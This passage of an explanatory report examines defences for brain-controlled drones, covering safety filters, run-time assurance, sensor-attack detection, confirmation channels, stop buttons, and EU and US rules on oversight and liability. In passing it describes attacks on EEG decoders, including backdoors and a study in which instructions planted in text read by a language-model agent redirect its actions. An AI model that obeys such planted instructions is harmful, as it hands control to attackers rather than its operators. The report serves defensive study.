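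The computer must also verify that the key belongs to the right headset. Bagley and colleagues recommend that manufacturers give each device its own signed digital credential. When the headset connects, the computer sends it a challenge that can be answered only with the matching private key. A stronger version derives the key from tiny manufacturing differences in the chip, so nobody has to store or record it in the factory. Neither version helps if the attacker gets hold of the headset. Someone within about a metre may be able to make a security check fail by disturbing the headset's power supply or clock at the right moment. The tools for simple attacks of this kind now cost a few hundred dollars.

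Digital signatures can protect the decoder as well. Its developer signs the finished file, and the computer loads it only if the signature matches. Bagley and colleagues recommend this for firmware, the low-level software built into a device. A signature shows who released the decoder and that nobody has changed it since, but a developer who trained it on poisoned recordings would sign the backdoor too. If recalibration changes the decoder each session, the new version also has to be signed before the flight, and the obvious place to do that is the operator's own computer, which the attacker may control.

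Information-flow control addresses an attacker who already has a program running on that computer. The 2022 paper *Enhancing the Security & Privacy of Wearable Brain-Computer Interfaces*, which reported more than 300 vulnerabilities in consumer headsets, also proposed such a system, called Argus. These systems generally label data and track it as it passes between programs. A rule could allow only the filter to read raw EEG, and only the decoder to send commands to the drone. Malicious software inserted between the two would then have no permission to read the signal or pass it on.

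The researchers report that Argus restricted the attacks they had found and added less than 15 per cent to the memory and processing load. That shows it works against known attacks, but they don't report testing it against someone who understood it and tried to get around it. Bagley and colleagues suggest a simpler measure against ransomware, strictly limiting which programs may run, which would also help here.

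| Measure | What it should stop | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypted radio link | Eavesdropping, including the recording of usable signals for replay | False signals at the electrodes, malicious software at either end |
| Headset credential and authentication tags | Data from another device, changes made on the way | A genuine headset that picks up a false signal, a stolen key |
| Counter and time limit | Replayed or delayed packets | Replay inside the computer after the check |
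| Signed decoder file | Replacement of the decoder | Poisoned training or calibration data, adversarial perturbations |
| Information-flow control | Unauthorised programs that read EEG or send commands | False data from an authorised program, flaws in the control system itself |

The link from the computer to the drone needs its own keys and counters. Otherwise, an attacker could send "land" directly to the aircraft, however well the headset is protected. None of the five measures would block the MIT team's false brain wave, because it enters at the electrodes, before there is any data to sign. Stopping it would require shielding or a reference channel at the headset. Misleading pictures on the operator's screen and patches in front of the drone's camera need separate defences.

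## Keeping a drone safe when its commands cannot be trusted

Shields, keys and detectors will not stop every false command, so a drone also needs protection that still works after one has got through. The operator can't provide much of it, because a correction by EEG arrives late. Suppose a drone flies at 3 metres a second, the operator needs 1 second to notice that it is going the wrong way, and the decoder needs 2 seconds of EEG to read the correction. By then the drone has travelled

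3 × (1 + 2) = 9 metres

and it still has to brake. If the decoder misreads the correction, a second attempt costs another 6 metres. The first defence therefore has to be on the aircraft, where software can react many times a second.

### The closest safe command

A safety filter is a component that changes a command as little as possible to keep the machine within safe limits. It receives each command just before the flight controller does, and it treats a command from the operator, a misreading and a forgery in the same way. Tan, Sundar and colleagues (2025), in *Secure Safety Filter*, write the filter as a small optimisation problem that the software solves at every time step. Among all commands u that satisfy

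h(next) ≥ (1 − γ) · h(now)

it picks the one that minimises

‖u − u_received‖²

Here h measures how far inside the safe region the drone is, and it falls to zero at the edge. The constant γ, between 0 and 1, sets what fraction of the remaining distance to the edge the drone may cover in one step. The drone therefore slows as it nears the edge and, in theory, never crosses it.

A drone flying straight at a wall is the simplest case. Suppose it must stay 2 metres away, and its approach speed may not exceed 0.5 per second times the distance left beyond that margin. If d is its distance from the wall in metres, the rule is

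v ≤ 0.5 × (d − 2)

The drone may approach the wall at no more than 2 metres a second when it is 6 metres away. The table shows what happens to a command to fly towards the wall at 3 metres a second.

| Distance from the wall | Fastest permitted approach | Speed the drone flies |
|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 4 m/s | 3 m/s |
| 8 m | 3 m/s | 3 m/s |
| 6 m | 2 m/s | 2 m/s |
| 4 m | 1 m/s | 1 m/s |
| 2 m | 0 m/s | 0 m/s |

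The filter does not change commands to fly away from the wall or along it. Without the filter, a drone that received this command 6 metres from the wall would hit it after 2 seconds, before the operator's correction arrived. With the filter, the drone's distance from the margin shrinks as 4 · e^(−0.5t), so after 3 seconds the drone is still about 2.9 metres from the wall.

The example assumes that the drone can change speed at once. To follow the rule, it has to brake at half its speed per second, which is 1.5 metres per second squared at 3 metres a second. At 100 kilometres an hour the figure is about 14, well over the acceleration of gravity, and the drone may not be able to brake that hard. A filter for fast flight therefore has to take the drone's speed and braking power into account as well as its position. *Barrier-Based Safety Filtering for Quadrotor Flight in Cluttered Environments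 Under Acceleration Limits* (2026) does this for drones that take acceleration commands. If a is the strongest braking available, a simple limit is

v ≤ √(2a · (d − 2))

*Onboard Safety Guarantees for Racing Drones* (2022) describes a filter for a drone with a human pilot. It also warns that the simplified models that many filters use become invalid at high speed.

### Filters in flight

These filters have better evidence than most defences of the decoder, because several teams have flown them. In *Safe Quadrotor Navigation using Composite Control Barrier Functions* (2025), researchers gave a real quadrotor a constant command to fly forward at 1 metre a second down a hallway full of obstacles. A decoder stuck on "forward" would produce much the same input. The filter steered the drone around some obstacles and over another, and left it hovering at a dead end. The main safety measure dipped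 slightly below zero at times, which they attributed to modelling errors and changing observations, but the drone never broke the original distance limits.

The most hostile test involved a crewed aircraft. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, put a filter on a modified F-16 fighter jet and had the pilot try to break its limits on purpose. Their filter does not search for the closest safe command. It mixes the pilot's command with a backup manoeuvre, in this case a level 180-degree turn:

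u = (1 − λ) · u_pilot + λ · u_backup, with λ = e^(−βh)

Far from a limit, λ is close to zero and the pilot has full control. At the limit it reaches one and the backup takes over completely. The constant β sets how early the backup starts to intervene.

In 14 tests over five flights in September 2024, the jet stayed within its altitude limits and did not cross a virtual fence, even while the pilot kept rolling towards it. The forces on the pilot exceeded their limit by fractions of a g because the real controls responded in a more complicated way than the modelled ones. The jet also bobbed gently up and down when the pilot pushed against an altitude limit, and near the lower limit the filter began intervening earlier than necessary. The same method had previously stopped a quadrotor flying at more than 100 kilometres an hour before it crossed a virtual fence.

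A pilot trying to break the limits is a fairly good stand-in for someone forging commands, and a much harder test than random decoding errors. However, the F-16 pilot could disengage the filter, and did so at the end of one test. A brain-controlled drone should not allow decoded commands to do this, since an attacker could then switch off the filter before sending the dangerous command.

### What an attacker can still do

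The filter prevents a collision, but an attacker can still steer the drone anywhere within the safe region. In a room 20 metres square with a 2-metre margin along each wall, the drone may fly over

(16 / 20)² = 64 per cent

of the floor, and an attacker who controls the decoder's output can choose where. Safety is kept and control integrity is lost. For a drone filming a crowd, this may be merely embarrassing. For an armed drone it is the more serious failure of the two, because a filter that stops the aircraft from hitting buildings places no limit on where it aims.

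Stricter rules could leave the attacker fewer options. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that most runtime assurance systems check only for immediate dangers, such as a collision or leaving the road. It proposes also checking whether the vehicle could still complete its mission after a high-level command, by reaching its checkpoints, staying out of restricted areas and not using up its remaining budget. On a delivery drone, this check could reject a forged "return" command halfway to the destination. It would also reject a genuine one from an operator who had changed their mind, so it suits fixed routes better than free flight.

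A filter also needs the drone's position. In *Safety-Critical Quadrotor Navigation Using Fourth-Order Control Barrier Functions* (2026), a quadrotor completed three flights among obstacles without a collision, but a motion-capture system around the flight space measured its position 240 times a second. An outdoor drone has no such system, and an attacker may falsify its sensor readings or, as with the umbrella pattern, mislead the network that interprets its camera images.

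Tan and colleagues tested an ordinary filter against false position data. A real quadrotor flew laps inside a virtual square 6 metres across while software altered one of its position readings in four ways. Random noise did no harm, but the drone left the square despite the filter when the reading was stuck at one value, scaled down to a quarter or shifted by 1.5 metres.

The secure version of the filter compares recent readings and commands to work out where the drone could be under every assumption about which sensor is giving false data. It then allows only commands that are safe for all of those positions. If one assumption puts the drone 1 metre from the edge and another puts it 2.5 metres away, the filter restricts commands as if the drone were 1 metre away. When no command is safe for every position, the drone receives a zero-velocity command. With this filter on, the drone returned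 to the square and stayed there under every attack.

The guarantee covers only one false measurement out of eight, and only while the filter can find a safe command. In the flights, the second set of readings was a copy of the first, with the attack added in software. Two real satellite receivers on one aircraft would probably both pick up the same false signal, leaving the filter no correct reading to compare.

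### Handing over to a simpler controller

Run-time assurance uses a simple, trusted controller to supervise a complex one. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) describes the standard arrangement, called Simplex. A capable but unverified controller flies the vehicle while a monitor checks how close the vehicle is to danger. If the vehicle gets too close, a simple, verifiable controller takes over. On a brain-controlled drone, the unverified controller would include the decoder and any onboard neural network. The backup might only be able to brake, hover and land.

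At every time step, the monitor has to work out whether the backup could still save the drone if it took over now. Suppose the backup can brake at 2 metres per second squared. From 3 metres a second, it needs

3² / (2 × 2) = 2.25 metres

to stop, plus whatever distance the drone covers while the computer reacts. As long as there is more room than that, the monitor leaves the complex controller in charge. The F-16 filter uses the same idea, and predicts where the backup turn would take the jet.

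Fighter jets already have a system of this kind. When it predicts that the aircraft will hit the ground, it rolls the wings level and pulls up. Such crashes are the leading cause of F-16 deaths. Singletary and colleagues consider a complete takeover disruptive and prefer to leave the pilot partial control. A complete takeover looks more attractive when the decoder may be under attack, because the attacker could use any control left to the pilot.

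Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues compare the drawbacks of filters and Simplex systems in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026). A filter can chatter, switching rapidly between corrections, and has to solve an optimisation problem while the vehicle moves. A Simplex system has to switch to its backup controller early if its designers can prove only that the backup works in a small range of situations. The researchers' own system, for mobile robots that follow a path, chooses between several backups to widen that range. It kept the robot safe both when they injected faults and when the main controller had learned by imitation.

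*Research on fuzzy PID Shared control method of small brain-controlled uav* describes a similar takeover for a quadrotor, but its designers wanted more accurate flight and tested the takeover by having the drone follow a rectangle at constant height. None of these systems would react to a forged command that was safe to carry out.

### Checking motion against physics

A drone's movements have to obey physics, so software can predict its next position from its last one and the power it sent to the motors. If y is the position the sensors report and ŷ is the prediction, the software raises an alarm when

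|y − ŷ| > a set threshold

*Robust and Efficient AI-Based Attack Recovery in Autonomous Drones* (2025) gives the example of a false satellite signal that makes a drone seem higher than it is. Without protection, the drone descends to correct the error and eventually lands. The defence detects that the motors could not have caused the apparent gain in height. It then ignores the false reading and uses predicted altitudes as a virtual sensor to return the drone to a safe height.

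Several studies measure how often a vehicle recovers from such an attack. DeLorean, the system in *Diagnosis-guided Attack Recovery for Securing Robotic Vehicles from Sensor Deception Attacks* (2022), identifies which sensors are under attack and removes them from the control loop. In tests on four real and two simulated vehicles, it completed the mission in 93 per cent of cases. *SpecGuard* (2024) reports a 92.1 per cent recovery rate for a method that also tries to follow the mission's rules during recovery. Its vehicles had no collisions even when recovery failed, though they broke a mission rule 13.5 per cent of the time.

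In SpecGuard's tests, however, DeLorean recovered about half as often as SpecGuard, which implies a rate of around 46 per cent instead of 93. The two studies used different tests and measures of success, and neither figure is much help in predicting how a different drone would do under a different attack.

Slow attacks are harder to catch. *Stability-Drift Early Warning for Cyber-Physical Systems Under Degradation Attacks* (2025) explains that these detectors respond well to a sudden jump but can take a long time to raise an alarm when a reading drifts. A false position that moves by 10 centimetres a second looks like ordinary measurement error from one second to the next, but after five minutes it is wrong by 30 metres.

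Newer methods actively test for attacks. Tian, Li and Zhong (2026), in *Zonotope-Based Active Exposure of Stealthy Deception Attacks in Sensor-Fusion Systems*, add small extra movements to the drone's controls. An uncompromised sensor's response should fall within a range the software can calculate, and a false response should eventually fall outside it. The method needs some sensors that the attacker can't reach, and the team tested it only on simulated drone navigation, with false satellite and laser-scanner readings. *Active Bayesian Inference for Robust Control under Sensor False Data Injection Attacks* (2026) describes a system that weighs uncertain alarms before deciding which sensors to trust. In a simulation of a pole balanced on a cart, it beat older methods most clearly when an attack was long or affected several sensors. It has not yet been tested on drones.

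These checks all detect false sensor readings, but they don't detect forged brain commands, because a drone that obeys a forged "turn left" moves exactly as the model predicts. They would detect a command altered after the prediction software received it, for instance if the drone turned left when the software predicted a right turn. If the command was forged or altered before then, only the operator would know it wasn't the one they intended.

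### Asking the operator to confirm

The drone could therefore ask. Command confirmation means that the system shows the decoded command and waits for a second signal before carrying it out. This works well against ordinary errors. If the decoder reads both the command and the yes-or-no answer correctly 80 per cent of the time, and its errors are independent, wrong commands get through only

0.2 × 0.2 = 4 per cent

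of the time instead of 20. The share of attempts that produce the right command falls from 80 to 64 per cent. The extra seconds make confirmation unsuitable for steering, but they are acceptable for "land" or "return" if the drone hovers in the meantime. The operator also has to see the real command, so an attacker who controls the screen could obtain a genuine "yes" to the wrong question.

A quicker alternative is to have two different decoders read the same EEG and let the drone act only when they agree. Tai (2026), in *Brain-Prompt Injection*, explains that this can fail against an attacker because one perturbation can mislead both decoders at once. If each decoder gives the attacker's answer 30 per cent of the time, both could do so up to 30 per cent of the time, rather than the 9 per cent expected if their errors were independent. The decoders' agreement on normal signals doesn't show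 how often an attack would mislead both.

Tai tested this on 5,400 recorded events in which people moved or imagined moving their left or right fist. The decoded commands went to a language-model agent, which chose between harmless test actions. When Tai computed changes that flipped both decoders' outputs, the agreement rule let every false command through. A separate confirmation signal that the attacker could not alter blocked them all.

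When that protection was set to accept no false commands, only 15 per cent of genuine ones got through, so an operator would need nearly seven attempts on average. A looser setting let through 45 per cent of genuine commands and 11.9 per cent of false ones. When the attacker could also alter the confirmation signal, almost all false commands passed. Tai simulated the isolation of the confirmation signal, in one version by taking it from another person's recordings, so the study shows how much a separate channel would help but not how to build one.

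The study also covers an attacker who plants instructions in the text that the language model reads. Checks on the EEG cannot detect this attack because it leaves the EEG unchanged. Tracking where each instruction came from blocked the attack in every test. A drone that used a language model to turn commands into flight plans would need a similar defense.

### Reading the operator's reaction to a mistake

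An error-related potential would let an operator object without giving a command, since the brain produces it as soon as the person notices a mistake. In the best-known attempt to use one, *Correcting Robot Mistakes in Real Time Using EEG Signals* (Salazar-Gomez, DelPreto and colleagues, 2017), people in 48-electrode caps watched an industrial robot called Baxter reach for one of two objects. A light showed them which object was correct. Baxter moved sideways to indicate its choice, and software examined the next 800 milliseconds of EEG. If the software found an error-related potential, Baxter switched to the other object.

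The decision took another 10 to 30 milliseconds. A drone flying at 3 metres a second would travel about 2.5 metres during the whole process, instead of 9. The users needed no training beyond 50 trials to calibrate the software.

The problem was the software's accuracy, which was 64 per cent in a later analysis of the recordings, where chance would give 56. *Brain Responses During Robot-Error Observation* (2017) describes the live performance as around chance. Baxter's first choice was correct in 70 per cent of trials. Because there were only two objects, Baxter's final choice was correct exactly when the software was, so on these figures Baxter would have done better by ignoring the person.

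When the software misread the person and Baxter did the opposite of what they wanted, the person's brain produced a second, stronger response. In the most common case, where Baxter had chosen correctly and then switched, later analysis detected this second response with 86.5 per cent accuracy. The response might be useful during an attack, because an operator whose drone disobeys a command is in a similar position. But the result comes from four people, and the software did not use the second response to correct the robot.

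*Error-related potentials detection to enhance human-robot collaboration* (Achanccaray, Clodic and Roy, 2026) reviews 13 laboratory studies, in which average detection accuracy ranged from 54 to 87.2 per cent. In most of them, the researchers programmed the robot to make a mistake in 20 to 35 per cent of trials, far more often than a useful drone would. If mistakes were rarer, false alarms would make up a larger share of all detections. Mental arithmetic during the task and boredom both weakened the brain's response to errors. A drone pilot is likely to experience similar mental load during a difficult manoeuvre and boredom on a long patrol.

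One reviewed study of emergency stops recorded participants' EEG while they watched an industrial arm crush or drop an object or move unexpectedly. A 250-millisecond stretch of EEG worked best for detecting their reactions. The researchers analysed the recordings afterwards and did not use them to stop the arm.

A brain-computer interface may be able to use brain signals to prevent some errors before anyone sees them. In *Closed-loop error damping in human BCI using pre-error motor cortex activity*, a classifier used motor cortex activity to detect when a user's control was going wrong, sometimes apparently before the movement went off course. Damping the movement at those moments raised the success rate, especially for users whose control was already poor. This could reduce ordinary errors, but an attacker who forged the brain signal might also forge the signs of good control.

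### A check on the same headset

A confirmation, an error-related potential or an "abort" command loses much of its value if it comes through the same headset as the forged command. Armengol-Urpi and colleagues injected false brain waves at the electrodes, so every program that reads the headset receives them. An attacker whose signal overrides the real one could forge a "yes" or hide the operator's reaction to the result. An attacker could also forge an error reaction, making the drone undo a correct command.

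Muscle signals are an obvious second channel for people who can use them, because they are harder than EEG to drown out by radio. In another study in the 2026 review, a system used a person's EEG to detect when a robot had picked the wrong drilling target, and the person corrected it with a hand gesture read from muscle signals. The robot ended up at the right target 97.3 per cent of the time, although the EEG detection was right only about 54 per cent of the time in tests with two people.

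They are not automatically independent, though. *Frequency Interception and Manipulation Vulnerabilities in Myoelectric-Computer Interface Signal Transmission* (Szczesniak, 2025) examines weaknesses in how muscle-controlled devices send their data. The radio experiments on a gesture armband also altered some gestures. If the armband and the headset connect to the same computer, an attacker who takes over that computer controls both.

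### Hovering on every doubt

The simplest response to a failed check is to stop and hover, and the secure safety filter does roughly this when it finds no safe command. But this gives an attacker an easy way to stop the drone, as does an interference alarm that halts the headset. If every failed check makes the drone hover for 5 seconds, an attacker who causes a failure every 5 seconds can hold it in place until its battery runs down. This takes far less skill than forging a chosen command, because any crude interference can make a check fail.

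Attackers can exploit other automatic responses in the same way. If a drone flies home whenever its commands seem unreliable, an attacker can send it home. If it lands, an attacker can bring it down, perhaps where they can pick it up. The designer has to decide which outcome would do the least harm, and that depends on where the drone flies. Stopping is safer indoors or above a crowd, where obeying a forged command could injure someone and stopping too often is only a nuisance. It is riskier over a battlefield, because a hovering drone is an easy target.

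A better compromise is probably to match the response to the command's risk. While a signal looks doubtful, the drone could keep accepting small, slow movements within the safety filter's limits, but require confirmation through a second channel for anything it can't easily undo, such as landing or releasing a load. An attacker could then still slow the mission down, but couldn't end it with just a burst of noise. There seems to be no published test of such a scheme on a brain-controlled drone.

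### A stop command with its own channel

The operator still needs a command for ending the flight when everything else has failed. That command is independent only if it bypasses the headset, the decoder, the decoder's computer and that computer's radio link. The simplest version is a hand-held button with its own transmitter and cryptographic key, which signals a separate receiver on the drone that can make the backup controller take over.

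Copying existing equipment is not enough, because a second headset of the same model would have the same weakness to radio as the first. *Synergistic Simplex* recommends using different algorithms or sensors, since redundant copies can fail together if they share a design fault. *GURU* (2026), which applies the Simplex arrangement to systems of AI agents, cites experience with digital controls in nuclear plants, where the main concern about copies failing together is a software fault they all share.

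A button is also faster. If the operator takes 1 second to notice a problem and half a second to press the button, the drone travels 4.5 metres instead of 9 before it reacts. Many of the people for whom researchers first developed BCIs can't press a button. They could use a voice command or a breath-operated switch, or an assistant could watch the drone directly and hold the button for them.

Stopping a drone can't mean cutting the power to its rotors, at least not above people. From 20 metres up it would hit the ground at about

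√(2 × 9.8 × 20) ≈ 20 metres a second

The stop command should start a controlled descent or a hover, which the simple backup controller carries out with sensors that don't depend on the suspect software.

Designers also have to choose what the drone does when it receives no signal on the stop channel. If it stops only when it receives a signal, an attacker can disable the stop button by jamming the channel. If it flies only while it keeps receiving a "continue" signal, jamming makes it stop, so the operator can always end the flight, but an attacker gains another way to ground the drone. The second design is safer for a drone near people. It won't work for a drone that has to fly beyond the range of its stop transmitter, and the operator would have to rely on limits set before take-off, such as a virtual fence and a maximum flight time.

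## What rules on human oversight require of brain-controlled machines

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, places extra duties on AI systems that it classes as high-risk. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, the people overseeing such a system must be able to interrupt it through a "stop" button "or a similar procedure" that halts it in a safe state.

The article doesn't require the stop to be independent of the system it stops. The maker of a brain-controlled drone could argue that a decoded "abort" is a similar procedure, even though an attacker could block it with a false brain wave at the electrodes. The article could also be read more strictly, because it requires that people can oversee the system "effectively", and a stop that can be blocked this way is hardly effective. No court or regulator appears to have chosen between the two readings.

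### Overseeing a machine that reads its overseer

Article 14 seems to be written for a person who looks at a system's output, such as a suggested diagnosis, and accepts or rejects it. With a BCI, the output is a guess about what that same person wants. This makes oversight easier because the operator knows best what they meant, but harder because the correction may have to pass through the system that made the mistake.

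The article requires that overseers can detect "anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance". If a decoder misreads one command in four, overseers already expect wrong commands, so a forged one is not unexpected. The manufacturer must also make the system's limitations clear. It could publish the error rate, but an operator could not use that to tell which errors were deliberate. Overseers must also be able to "remain aware" of the human tendency to rely too much on AI output, but awareness may not help much. Participants in Baker and colleagues' team experiment knew that their AI adviser could be wrong, and its wrong advice still misled them more often than not.

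Article 15 covers attackers, whom Article 14 does not mention. Its 2024 version requires high-risk systems to resist outsiders' attempts to alter their use, outputs or performance. It lists poisoned training data, tampered pre-trained models and inputs designed to mislead a model, a list that nearly matches the published attacks on EEG decoders. The table applies both articles to the attacks.

| Attack | Article 14 (oversight) | Article 15 (cybersecurity) |
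|---|---|---|
| False brain wave sent by radio | A stop, useful only if it bypasses the headset | General duty to resist outsiders |
| Adversarial perturbation of the EEG | A stop, with the same limit | Listed, as an input designed to mislead |
| Backdoor in the decoder | Little help until the trigger arrives | Listed, as poisoned data or a tampered model |
| Replayed recording | A stop, with the same limit | General duty only, since the recording itself is genuine |
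| False warning or camera picture | Ability to monitor the system and avoid over-reliance | Unclear if the display is not part of the AI system |
| Printed patch in front of the camera | A stop, if the operator can use it in time | Listed, as an input designed to mislead |

Neither article sets a minimum accuracy, so it is unclear from the wording whether Chen and colleagues' hardened decoder, which was 53 per cent accurate under their strongest attack, would be good enough. Article 15 requires measures against the listed attacks only where those measures are appropriate, so much will depend on technical standards and inspectors' judgement.

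### Why the Act covers a wheelchair better than a drone

These duties do not apply to a purely military drone. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, shows that the exclusion for AI systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes" is still in force. The Act does cover a system that also has civilian uses, even temporary ones, according to the passage quoted in European Student Think Tank's *Blind Spots in AI Governance* (2025). A company that sold the same decoder to an army and to a power-line inspection firm could therefore not rely on the exclusion for its sale to the inspection firm.

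Even then, Articles 14 and 15 would probably not apply directly. The Act sorts products that already have their own EU safety laws into two groups. In the 2024 version, the second group (Section B of Annex I) includes uncrewed aircraft under the EU's aviation regulation and their remote-control equipment, which would seem to include a headset and decoder. Only a few of the Act's provisions apply to high-risk AI in this group, and Articles 14 and 15 are not among them. Instead, the Commission must take the high-risk requirements into account when it writes new aviation rules. The protection of a civilian brain-controlled drone therefore depends largely on aviation rules. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) reports that the 2026 amendments changed those rules too.

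The Act might also cover brain-controlled machines as emotion recognition systems, which are on a separate list of high-risk uses, Annex III. It defines these as systems that infer "emotions or intentions" from biometric data, and it defines biometric data broadly enough to include processed physiological measurements that relate to a person. Taken literally, these definitions could cover a decoder that infers the intention to turn left from an EEG, and both articles would then apply to it. However, the Act's other provisions on such systems concern feelings, and it would be odd to treat a steering device as an emotion detector. UOC's *The EU's AI Act could indirectly regulate emerging neurotechnologies* (2026), an article on research by the law scholar Miguel Ángel Elizalde, explains that the Act was not designed for neurotechnology but may still regulate some of it. One of his examples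 is an aeroplane flown through a BCI.

The Act's application to a brain-controlled wheelchair or artificial arm is clearer if the machine counts as a medical device. Lawmakers kept medical devices that contain AI within the Act, notes CPME (2026), the association of European doctors, which objects to a new proposal to reconsider that decision. The Act's rules on stopping and on cyberattacks are therefore likely to protect many of the people for whom BCIs were first developed, but not bystanders beneath a drone.

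Two definitions weaken that protection. A change to a product counts as a "substantial modification" only if the original safety assessment did not foresee it. Recalibrating a decoder is foreseeable, so a company could have the decoder assessed once and then retrain it every morning on new recordings, giving an attacker a chance to poison it each time. A "serious incident" requires serious harm to people, property or the environment, a disruption of critical infrastructure or a breach of fundamental rights. An attack that briefly turned a wheelchair the wrong way without hurting anyone might not have to be reported, even though it would be a useful warning.

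None of these duties applies yet. The 2026 amendments postponed Article 14 to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for products under Annex I, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*. Systems built only for scientific research are exempt, an exemption that would cover most experiments on brain-controlled drones so far.

### Headsets and implants

The headset may fall under other laws, depending on whether its maker sells it as a consumer or medical device. Mahieu (2025), in *Why EU Policy Must Catch Up to the Neurotechnology Boom*, points out that consumer EEG devices have to meet only general product-safety and digital rules, whereas medical ones need an outside assessment. Tarkhani and colleagues found the vulnerabilities in consumer headsets.

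One of those digital rules is the Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on the security of connected products. In *Europe's AI Rulebook Leaves the Mind Exposed*, Colarocco argues that the Act covers neural implants but treats them much like a connected thermostat, which he calls "a dangerous illusion of adequacy". He is probably wrong that it covers implants, because it excludes products that come under the EU's medical-device regulation. For an ordinary headset, the Act's rules would be an improvement. They require manufacturers to protect data and commands against unauthorised changes. A standard way to do this is to use the keys and counters that stop replay over a radio link. The rules don't specifically address a false signal picked up by the electrodes.

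Since 2023, Section 524B of the US Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act has required companies seeking approval for a medical device that can connect to the internet to show how they will find and repair security flaws, and to list the software it contains. This would apply to a brain implant on general sale, but not to a soldier's headset with no medical purpose. If a paralysed person used an approved implant to fly a drone, the law would cover the implant but not the drone.

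Assessment before sale does not guarantee security. *Cybersicherheit von Gehirn-Computer-Schnittstellen* (Martini and Kemper, 2022), a German legal study of BCI security, cites tests in which Germany's federal cybersecurity office found flaws, some of them serious, in every networked medical product it examined. Martini and Kemper consider attacks on integrity probably the most serious kind, because an attacker who controls the decoder's output controls the device.

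### The rule for American weapons

Directive 3000.09, the US Defense Department's main policy on autonomy in weapons, was reissued in January 2023. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. It also requires designers to reduce the chance of failures that cause unintended engagements, including failures caused by jamming, spoofing and cyberattacks. For an armed drone, this comes closer than Article 14 to requiring control integrity. A forged command to fire would be an obvious example of what the directive is meant to prevent.

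The directive does not cover unarmed drones or munitions that a person guides manually. A drone that an operator steers into its target by motor imagery might count as manually guided, which would exempt the weapon most exposed to a forged steering command. The directive would cover a drone that selects its own targets after decoding an "attack" command from the operator's brain signals. It has no special requirements for brain signals, and it is internal policy, so applying it is up to the department.

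The same department funded the best-known military programme in this field. In 2018 its research agency, DARPA, announced Next-Generation Nonsurgical Neurotechnology (N3), which aimed to develop devices that could both read from and write to the brains of healthy service members without surgery. DARPA chose six research teams the following year and named drone control as one possible use. N3 was public, and no published result appears to show one of its devices flying a drone. Claims that armed forces secretly fly drones by thought go well beyond this evidence. *The Brain as a Battlefield*, published by the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP, 2026), describes defence neurotechnology as at an even earlier stage than civilian neurotechnology.

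### What the Commission's ethics advisers recommend

On 8 September 2026, the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies, which advises the European Commission, published a statement on AI combined with neurotechnology. In the Ethics Advice Mechanism's *Governing neuro-AI*, the group argues that regulators should look beyond single devices to the whole infrastructure that collects and reuses brain data, including data pipelines, models and interfaces. An attacker might use any of these against a drone, but the group's stated concern is what such systems could infer about people and how the systems could influence them.

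Its five recommendations, as summarised in ERA Portal Austria's *Experts call for a new approach to Neuro-AI governance* (2026), cover data protection, responsible development, individual rights, public capacity to govern the technology, and a review of existing EU law. One recommends protection against "disproportionate control", meaning control over people through their brain data. None specifically addresses preventing an attacker from taking over a machine. The proposed review of EU law would be a natural place to raise this problem.

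Curtis writes in *Safeguarding human agency in the age of neurotechnology* that UNESCO's recommendation on neurotechnology, which its 194 member states adopted in November 2025, supports "meaningful human oversight". The recommendation states ethical principles rather than setting a security standard.

### The dispute over military use

Supporters of military BCIs argue that the devices let a soldier act quickly with both hands free. NeuroDoctrine's founder adds that BCIs keep a person in charge of the weapon. In *The Future Interface of Neurotechnologies, Security and Drone Warfare*, Jolivet (2025) predicts that brain-machine interfaces "will be essential in the development of land-based military drones". That prediction is hard to reconcile with current headsets, which are slower and less accurate than a hand controller. Jolivet also warns that security risks grow as devices get better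 at sending signals into the brain as well as reading from it.

Critics see the interface as a new weakness. Guerin (2026), in *Neuro-Cyberattack*, writes that connecting a soldier's brain to military networks gives the enemy "an unprecedented axis of penetration". Much of his argument concerns devices that stimulate the brain, which he fears an attacker could use to injure soldiers or alter their moods. That does not apply to an EEG headset that only reads signals, like those in the drone flights described earlier. But he also describes attackers who mask the signal with noise or alter it before it is digitized, and the MIT radio experiment showed in 2023 that it can be altered at the electrodes.

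The two sides are partly talking about different risks. Military Times reported in January 2026 on a $1.2 million US Air Force project with the company Neurable to monitor mental fatigue through headphones. Neurable's co-founder Adam Molnar said that anyone who hacked the brain data "would not be able to make sense of it", which addresses the privacy risk. If the headset were steering a drone, an attacker could replay a recording without making sense of it, knowing only which command it had produced.

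The United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR, 2025) notes that military uses of neurotechnology have received less attention than civilian ones. *Innovations Dialogue 2025* (2026), the report on a later UNIDIR conference, mentions direct links between operators and uncrewed systems among the uses that military laboratories are exploring, and warns of complex legal and ethical challenges.

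### Who answers for a command nobody intended

When a soldier presses a trigger, investigators can usually take the press as evidence that the soldier meant to fire. A decoded command is much weaker evidence, particularly if it is rare. Suppose a decoder has five commands and is right 98 per cent of the time, the accuracy NeuroDoctrine claims. Its errors are spread evenly over the four wrong commands, and the operator means "release" once in every thousand commands. The share of recorded "release" commands that the operator intended is then

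(0.001 × 0.98) / (0.001 × 0.98 + 0.999 × 0.02/4) ≈ 0.16

Even without an attack, five out of six logged orders would be mistakes, so a court that treated the log as proof of an order would usually be wrong.

If the operator did not intend the command, responsibility could fall on the company that built the decoder, the commander who approved it for that task or an attacker whom nobody may ever identify. The operator could arguably share responsibility, since knowingly using unreliable equipment near other people puts them at risk. That argument is weaker if the operator is a soldier who was ordered to wear the headset. James Giordano, a neuroethicist at the US National Defense University, speaking for himself, told Military Times that any use of troops' neural data requires "ongoing, active informed consent", with no penalty for refusing. He was talking about monitoring, but whether a soldier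 could refuse the headset also affects how far the soldier can be blamed for what it transmits. Guerin asks whether the law needs a new offence, a "neuro-cyber war crime", but he means attacks on the soldier's mind, so the offence would not settle who is responsible to the people a hijacked drone injures.

A confirmation step would make the record more reliable. If the system asked the operator to confirm each "release" and read the yes-or-no answer correctly 98 per cent of the time, the intended share would rise to

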